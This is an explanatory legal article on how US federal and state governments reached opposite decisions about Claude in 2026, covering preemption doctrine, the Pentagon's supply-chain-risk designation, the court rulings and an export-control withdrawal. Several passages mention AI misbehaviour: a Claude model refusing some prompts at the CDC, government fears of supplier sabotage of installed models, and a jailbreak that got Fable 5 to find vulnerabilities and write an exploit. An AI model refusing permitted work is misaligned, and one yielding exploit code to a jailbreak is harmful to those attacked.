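# Conflicting federal and state decisions about deploying the same AI model

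## Federal and state powers over the same AI model

In June 2026, California offered Claude, the AI model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, to all its state agencies at half price. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March and was excluding Claude from its contracts at the time.

A supply-chain-risk designation is a federal finding that a supplier's product could endanger government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude the product from federal contracts. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a California federal judge ruled it unlawful retaliation in August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court sided with the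 Pentagon in September.

The two governments can differ like this because the United States divides power between a federal government and fifty states, each with its own legislature, budget and agencies. Divided authority means that the federal government and a state each decide about the same model under their own powers, and neither has to follow the other. The Constitution contains rules for when the two conflict. Courts worked out most of these rules long before AI, in disputes over banks, immigration, sports betting and the clean-up of a nuclear weapons site.

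### Buying, regulating and banning

A government can act on an AI model in three different ways. It can buy the model for its own staff or refuse to (procurement). It can regulate the company that makes the model, as California does through SB 53, a law on the safety practices of companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). It can also order the model off the market, for everyone or for some users. Federal export controls can have this effect because they require a licence before listed software reaches foreign countries or persons.

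Federal actions against an AI model differ in how far they reach. A refusal to buy binds federal agencies and, through contract terms, the firms that sell to them. A regulation binds the model's maker. An order to withdraw the model from the market takes it away from its customers, which may include other governments. A state can therefore usually disregard a federal refusal to buy, but it cannot use a model that a federal order has withdrawn from everyone.

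Since either level of government may buy or restrict, there are four combinations:

| | The state buys | The state restricts |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government buys | ChatGPT: federal agencies and Pennsylvania have both bought it for their staff | Clearview AI: federal immigration officers use this face-recognition service, while a 2022 court settlement keeps it out of Illinois agencies |
| The federal government restricts | Claude: the Pentagon excluded it in 2026, while California offered it to every agency | DeepSeek: the US Navy and Texas both told their staff in early 2025 not to use the Chinese chatbot |

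"Restricts" covers several legal instruments here. Texas made a rule for its own devices, the Pentagon used contracting statutes, and the Illinois limit on Clearview came from a lawsuit by private groups. The instrument used matters a good deal in court.

### When federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Preemption is the displacement of state law under that clause, and it comes in three kinds.

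Express preemption applies where a statute explicitly displaces state law. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it barred states from enforcing laws on the rates, routes or services of air carriers. Even without such a provision, field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room to regulate. Conflict preemption applies where a person cannot obey both federal and state law, or where the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

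When Congress occupies a whole field of regulation, states cannot enforce even rules that match the federal ones. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Arizona's 2010 immigration law, S.B. 1070, had made it a state crime for immigrants to fail to carry their federal registration papers, and the federal government sued. Arizona argued that it had merely adopted the federal standard, but the Court struck the provision down because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration.

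Another provision made it a crime, with up to six months in jail, for an unauthorised immigrant to look for work. Congress had imposed penalties on employers but had considered and rejected criminal penalties for workers, so the Court held that the provision upset a balance Congress had struck deliberately. A clause in the federal statute expressly barred most state penalties on employers and did not mention workers, but the Arizona provision was still invalid because the ordinary conflict test applies even when a statute has such a clause. The Court found that a provision allowing state police to arrest people without a warrant on suspicion that they were deportable created the same sort of obstacle. It let the remaining provision, which required police to check the immigration status of people they had stopped for other reasons, stand for the time being, because Congress had encouraged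 states to share such information and no state court had yet interpreted the requirement.

Courts presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. The extent of federal legislation therefore counts heavily. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that penalised employers of unauthorised workers, when federal law had barely touched the subject. By 2012 Congress had enacted a detailed scheme, and the Court ruled against Arizona in a case about the state's own immigration law.

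AI in early 2026 looked more like the 1976 case. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, found no significant federal AI legislation, while 38 states had adopted AI laws in 2025 alone. To argue conflict, the federal government has to identify a federal law that the state law conflicts with.

Someone also has to invoke preemption in court. A company can raise it as a defence when a state prosecutes, or sue the state official beforehand if there is a credible threat of enforcement. The United States can sue too, and so can another state if it can show an injury of its own. Ropes & Gray advises that companies have to keep complying with the state law until a court rules.

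### What the two governments may not do to each other

Congress may override a state's law, but the anti-commandeering rule, which dates from the 1990s, bars it from giving the state orders. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision requiring states to either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

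The Supreme Court stated the anti-commandeering rule most fully in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A federal statute forbade states to "authorize" sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed parts of its ban, and the sports leagues sued. They argued that Congress had only told states what not to do, whereas the earlier cases concerned orders to act. The Court called the distinction empty because an order to keep a law on the books is still an order to a legislature. Within a year of the decision, six states had legalised sports betting, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*.

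Under *Murphy*, a federal provision can validly preempt state law only if it regulates private actors rather than commanding the state government. The airline statute is worded like an order to the states, but the Court treated it as giving airlines a right to operate free of state rules. As an exception, states must comply with federal laws that apply equally to states and private parties engaged in the same activity, such as selling drivers' personal data.

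Congress could ban the sale of an AI model to anyone, including state agencies. It could probably also give developers a federal right to be free of state safety rules, which would make California's SB 53 unenforceable. But it could not order California's legislature to repeal SB 53 or make state inspectors enforce a federal AI statute. The law professor Stephen Vladeck (2026) made a similar point to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March, testifying that Congress has no power to dictate a state legislature's policies.

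The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity protects the federal government from the states. It began with *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from imposing a tax on the Bank of the United States that it imposed on no other bank in the state. For a long time, courts could strike down any state law that made federal work more expensive. Under the narrower modern test, restated in *United States v. Washington* (2022), a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors.

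That case concerned Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site that private firms are cleaning up for the federal government. Washington State passed a law presuming that certain illnesses among federal contract workers there came from the job, which made compensation easier to win. The federal government paid those claims and estimated that between $17 million and $37 million was at stake. A unanimous Court struck the law down because it singled out people working for the United States. A state may impose costs that fall on everyone alike, and Congress can consent even to discriminatory laws if it does so clearly.

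Under this test, a state could require every AI developer to publish safety results, even if federal agencies paid more for software as a result. A state law aimed only at companies that supply the Pentagon would probably be invalid. The boundary is less clear when a state regulates a business whose main customer is the federal government, as in *GEO Group v. Newsom*, a case about private immigration detention in California.

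The market participant rule matters most for purchases like California's. Its leading case is the Supreme Court's *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A court had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up the harbour, which was expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years, and the order made no allowance for labour disputes. The agency therefore required every contractor to accept an agreement with the building unions that included a ten-year promise not to strike. Non-union employers sued, arguing that federal labour law displaced the requirement.

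The Court ruled against them unanimously. It reasoned that preemption applies to state regulation, and that a state that owns and manages property has to deal with private firms as any owner does. The Court gave the example of Los Angeles, which could not refuse to renew a taxi company's licence until the company settled a strike, because licensing is a regulatory power. If the city had been buying taxi rides for its own employees, it could well have threatened to hire another firm if the strike went on.

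The test is whether the state is pursuing the kind of interest a private buyer would have, by means open to a private buyer. It can be awkward to apply, since a government may use its purchases to punish conduct it dislikes. Wisconsin lost on that ground in *Gould* (1986) after refusing to buy from repeat violators of labour law, and Massachusetts lost in *Crosby* (2000) over a purchasing rule aimed at companies doing business in Burma. The *Boston Harbor* rule is also a presumption about what Congress intended, so Congress could probably rebut it by legislating clearly.

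### Presidential orders and federal money

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself cancel any of those laws. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws priority over state law, but an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. It can displace state law only if it is backed by a statute or by a regulation that Congress authorised an agency to make.

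The Supreme Court applied this limit to George W. Bush in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Bush had directed state courts to give effect to an international judgment about foreign prisoners whom the states had not told of their right to consular help. Texas refused, and the Court held that the president's memorandum could not override the state's rules of criminal procedure, even though presidents have broad power over foreign affairs.

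Lawyers often analyse such cases with a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. Congress had not been entirely silent on state AI laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that Congress later declined to put a similar ban in the annual defence act. The firm suggests this may be a sign that Congress did not want to shut the states out.

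The general rule does not fully protect states. When a statute gives the executive discretion, the president's use of it can override state law, and in *Arizona* the Court relied partly on the discretion of federal immigration officials. A commentary in the Cato Institute's *Arizona v. United States* objects that a president could then decline to enforce a statute and also stop the states from enforcing it, against the wishes of the Congress that passed it. Courts have also tended to side with the federal government, and SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown three-scenario model to federalism conflicts* notes that federal judges frequently dismiss federalism objections when they uphold executive action.

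A president has much more freedom in the government's own purchasing. In 2001 Bush ordered that agencies neither require nor forbid union agreements on federal and federally funded building projects. Unions challenged the order in the case that the Justice Department's *Building and Construction v. Allbaugh* concerns, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2002. The court treated the government as a buyer, much as the Supreme Court had treated Massachusetts.

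Congress's other lawful way to influence the states is to offer them grants with conditions. A state that dislikes the conditions can turn the money down. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required that the spending serve the general welfare, that Congress state the condition unambiguously, that the condition relate to the purpose of the programme, and that it not induce the states to act unconstitutionally. The Court added that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion.

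In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that a funding condition amounted to compulsion. Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion risked losing all its existing Medicaid money. That money made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, compared with less than half of one per cent at stake in *Dole*. Seven justices held that the states had no real choice. The Court has never said where between those two shares pressure becomes compulsion.

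Trump's order also uses funding conditions. It directs the Commerce Department to specify when states with restrictive AI laws would lose eligibility for some federal broadband funds, and tells other agencies to look for discretionary grants that could carry similar conditions. Statutory authority is again the difficulty, because the power to set conditions belongs to Congress and agencies can impose only those it has authorized. The order also asks the president's advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, with an exception for state governments' own procurement, so states could still choose their own AI suppliers.

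### Four questions for any conflict

A reader who meets a new dispute of this kind can get a long way with four questions.

- Who is acting? Congress can displace state law. A president or an agency needs authority from Congress to do so.
- Is the government acting as a buyer or as a regulator? A state that is simply buying is largely outside preemption, unless its purchasing rule is really a punishment.
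- Under what statute? A contracting statute, an export-control statute and a grant programme reach different people, and some federal claims turn out to have no statute under them.
- Against whom is the measure directed? Congress may regulate a company but not command a legislature, and a state may regulate a company but not single it out for working for the federal government.

In the events of June 2026, the Pentagon acted against a supplier as a buyer, under two federal purchasing statutes. California also acted as a buyer and regulated nobody. Neither decision required anything of the other government, so a court would have had no conflict to resolve under the Supremacy Clause.

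## Claude: restricted by the federal government, bought by California

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon recorded no concern about it as a supply chain risk until March 2026. By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over contract terms. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, described the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts.

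### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security work. Their usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the models.

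For a long time the Pentagon did not object to the limits. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the civilian government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

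The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

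Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued in part that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not have been enough.

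On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, extending to all vendors a term it had been negotiating with Anthropic. Both sides made their case in public, Amodei in a long essay and a *New York Times* interview. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth said would let it compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

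### Three federal measures

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He cited no statute. Within days, the Office of Personnel Management, the GSA and the Treasury moved to cut off Claude.

About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to write a brochure for its civilian customers.

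The formal designations came on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. One letter was issued under Section 3252 and the other under Section 4713, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* on Wiley Connect. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

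Of these measures, only the contractor ban could have restricted a state body's unrelated use of Claude. A public university with a Pentagon research contract does business with the military, so Hegseth's post, read literally, would have barred it from buying Claude subscriptions for its students. The government later conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. According to Lawfare, a Justice Department lawyer told Lin at a hearing on 30 July that the ban was no longer part of the case, but Hegseth had not rescinded it by the time she ruled.

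### What Sections 3252 and 4713 cover

In 2010, Congress created the power now found in Section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon systems open to attack. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system, so as to spy on, disrupt or degrade it.

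To exclude a supplier on this ground, the secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials;
2. find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
3. notify the relevant committees of Congress, telling them which milder measures he considered and why they would not do.

The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

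The exclusion applies to the Pentagon's "covered systems", which are national security systems such as those used for intelligence work, for commanding forces or inside weapons. It extends to a contractor's equipment only if the contract requires that equipment or depends on it significantly. It does not cover equipment a contractor buys incidentally. Lin noted that Section 3252 does not let the secretary keep a company out of other government agencies or make all defence contractors stop working with it.

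Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the head of each federal executive agency a similar power over that agency's own purchases of information technology, including systems unrelated to national security. It also defines risk more broadly than Section 3252, covering what "any person" may do and not just "an adversary", and including extracting data and "otherwise" manipulating a product. The agency normally has to notify the supplier and hear its reply before deciding, but it can delay that step when national security makes the matter urgent. The 2018 act also provides for orders that exclude a supplier from the whole federal government. Wiley Rein noted in April that the government had issued no such order against Anthropic.

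Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file two cases. It filed both on the same day, one in the D.C. Circuit about Section 4713 and one before Lin in San Francisco about Section 3252 and the two social media posts.

Neither statute's text restricts state purchasing. A Section 3252 designation does not extend to the Treasury or the Department of Agriculture, so it can hardly extend to a California state department. Section 4713 lets heads of federal agencies act only on their own agencies' procurement. Either designation applies to a state body only when it works for the Pentagon. The public university with the research contract would have to keep Claude out of that project if the contract required it, but could use Claude everywhere else on campus. States are much more exposed to a federal order aimed at the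 model itself, such as the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

### Who controls the model

The government argued that a military must decide for itself how to use its equipment. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Michael declared that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also declared that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The government's lawyers added that a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

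Anthropic had answers to some of this. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem at the disease-control agency. But the telephone call understandably worried the Pentagon, because a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier to decide whether an exception is justified.

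The government also based its case on the technology itself. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael described AI models as acutely vulnerable to manipulation and warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that a hostile company controlled. A buyer that cannot inspect how a product reaches its answers has to rely on the firm that trained it, and the Pentagon said it could no longer trust a firm that had attacked it in the press during negotiations. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle said that Anthropic had the technical ability to interfere with critical military operations, Courthouse News reported.

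Anthropic replied with evidence about how the Pentagon runs Claude. An installed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. An update replaces the whole model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the Pentagon approves it. The government presented no evidence against this account. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

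Some of the government's actions were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials were discussing possible collaboration on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

The government narrowed its argument as the litigation went on. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about model updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that access to installed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might plant something in a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other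 opaque AI model, so the only remaining difference between Anthropic and other developers was trust.

Distrust is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may pick any AI vendor. A designation also keeps a company out of other firms' Pentagon contracts and publicly marks it as a danger to national security. The government argued that it needed this power because ordinary procurement rules could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned subcontractors in his memorandum, and that procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has debarred.

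### The August and September rulings

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction stopping all the measures before her. It did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which was not part of her case. The GSA restored Claude to its services on 3 April. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Much of the evidence of motive came from Hegseth, who had condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic became more hostile in the press.

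The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this. The limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes certain things away. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. She saw no reason to treat Anthropic differently.

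She found that Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary and does not cover a vendor that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped some required steps. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure was available but gave no reasons, and his letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

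Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, because it had cited the relevant procurement statutes only in passing. It also lost some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Lin found a permanent injunction appropriate and left its terms to a separate order. She stressed that the government could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. It weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national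 security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The decision depended heavily on what "manipulate" and "deny" mean in Section 4713. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so a supplier must have some ill intent to count as a risk. The majority disagreed, as CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant, and a company that openly forbids some uses of its product can be a supply chain risk.

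Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Newsday reported. She read Section 4713 as a law against deliberate subversion by deception. In her view, the majority's decision made any contractor a risk if it was willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

Both readings have drawbacks. Commercial software usually comes with licence terms that limit its use, and under the majority's reading an agency could treat many such terms as grounds for exclusion. Under Henderson's reading, the government could not use Section 4713 against a supplier that openly reserved the right to switch a product off. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from that supplier, but it would need other powers to keep the product out of its contractors' work.

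The two courts reviewed different measures, and each measure now has its own result:

| Federal measure | Whom it restricted | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin: unlawful retaliation, without due process |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Every firm doing business with the military | Lin: beyond his legal authority |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin: unlawful |
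| Section 4713 designation | Suppliers to the Pentagon's information systems | D.C. Circuit: lawful |

The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, so the courts could disagree about what counts as one without contradicting each other. Their findings about speech are harder to reconcile. The officials, the week and Michael's memorandum were the same in both cases, but Lin saw direct evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no unlawful motive.

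Anthropic emphasized this when it asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its arguments. Anthropic argued that the majority had given the Secretary of War almost unchecked power over contractors. It also objected that Hegseth had justified skipping the required notice with a single sentence about urgency, an error the majority excused as harmless. Anthropic pointed out that under the court's own precedents even alleged foreign terrorist organisations get more procedural protection than it had received.

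The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the San Francisco case, the government had appealed against the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

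### California's order and its purchase of Claude

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026, four days after Lin's injunction. The order does not mention Anthropic. Section 2 requires the state's chief information security officer to examine "any new designations" in which federal authorities label a company a supply chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state's Department of General Services and Department of Technology must issue guidance that lets agencies easily keep buying from the company. The order does not specify what happens if the officer finds a designation justified.

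The word "new" makes it doubtful that section 2 requires a review of Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had designated the company 27 days before Newsom signed. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, but a reaffirmation is most naturally a continuation of the original decision. One could still argue that it was a new designation. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that Anthropic took the reaffirmation seriously enough to file a second petition against it.

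Newsom also allowed, but did not require, the officer to review "other federal procurement changes" that might improperly restrict purchasing. Trump's order to all agencies would fit that description better than the designation does.

California did not need a review to buy Claude, but guidance from the security officer could still be useful. A purchasing official who sees that the Pentagon has called a product a security risk may well hesitate to buy it, even if the purchase is legal.

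California made its half-price agreement with Anthropic in June. At the time, Lin's injunction blocked the presidential order, the contractor ban and the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 designation was in force. The agreement fit another part of Newsom's order, which gave state bodies 120 days to help employees get access to vetted AI tools for general use.

The Pentagon and California could reach opposite decisions about Claude without disagreeing about the model, because they wanted it for different purposes. The Pentagon wanted a model for every lawful military purpose and regarded the supplier's limits on two of them, autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, as a threat to its operations. California wanted a general tool for its employees, whose work does not involve autonomous warfare, so the limits affected it little. The limit on mass surveillance also matched the state's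 own policy, as Newsom listed mass surveillance among the risks of AI that the state should guard against.

### Selling to both governments

A company that wants to sell to both the Pentagon and California faces competing demands. Hegseth's January instruction requires a Pentagon supplier to accept any lawful use of its AI. In section 1 of his order, Newsom asked two departments to recommend, by late July, new certifications in which a company would explain its safeguards against misuse of its technology. The possible subjects include illegal content, harmful bias, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance and detention.

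These conditions conflict less than they seem to, because California would ask mostly about unlawful uses and the Pentagon's clause covers only lawful ones. A company can also set different terms for different customers, as Anthropic did when it gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial clients.

Problems would arise if California asked companies to certify everything they do, not only the product the state is buying. Anything a company allowed the Pentagon to do could then count against it when it sells to California. Newsom's wording allows either approach, though he told the departments to stay within existing procurement law. A certificate for the whole company would also look more like regulation than a buyer's specification, which would make a preemption challenge easier.

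Newsom also asked for recommendations on keeping out contractors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such a rule would affect a company only after it lost in court, so agreeing to the Pentagon's terms would not by itself exclude it.

Many more firms use Claude than sell it, and some of them work for both the Pentagon and California. According to Wiley Connect's summary, the Justice Department said in the hearings before the March injunction that the Section 3252 designation applied only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. It said contractors could use Claude for commercial clients and other federal agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, though the Pentagon could still forbid this by other means.

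A consultancy could therefore build a benefits system for California with Claude while working on a logistics tool for the Pentagon. The consultancy would be wise to keep the two projects apart and to check the Pentagon contract before using Claude on the logistics tool, even as a coding assistant. The Justice Department's statements concerned the designation that Lin later struck down, and they do not settle what the surviving designation under Section 4713 allows. The Pentagon's chief information officer had also instructed components to write the prohibition into all current and future defence contracts.

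After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping altogether goes further than the statutes require, but a contractor may have commercial reasons for caution. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly enforce Hegseth's ban by giving no more work to firms that kept dealing with Anthropic.

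## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models and what it meant for state users

California can still buy Claude when a federal agency stops buying it, but an export control restricts the seller and can make a model unavailable to states as well. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter that the Commerce Department had sent only to the company. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer in the world, including state governments.

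### What the order required

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

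An American in a state office therefore lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell her apart from a user abroad. The order did cover other state employees, such as foreign researchers at public universities. To separate its users, Anthropic would probably have needed state customers to confirm the citizenship or residence status of everyone with a login.

The immediate loss was small because the models had been out for only three days. It could have been larger for an agency whose software switches automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies with such software to expect interruptions and advised them to check their data rules and validation procedures before moving work to another model. A state benefits office would have to make the same checks while claimants waited.

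The market participant rule did not help states, because it does not entitle them to a product that the supplier may not sell. Commerce had not commandeered any state, because it had regulated a private company. A state could have sued as an injured customer, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The state would therefore have had to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority.

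### The disputed reason

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

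David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

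Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only a narrow jailbreak. In its own tests on the same examples, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the one exploit. The tests covered only the examples in the Amazon report, so they don't show what else the technique might have unlocked. The government has published no assessment to compare with Anthropic's results.

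In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

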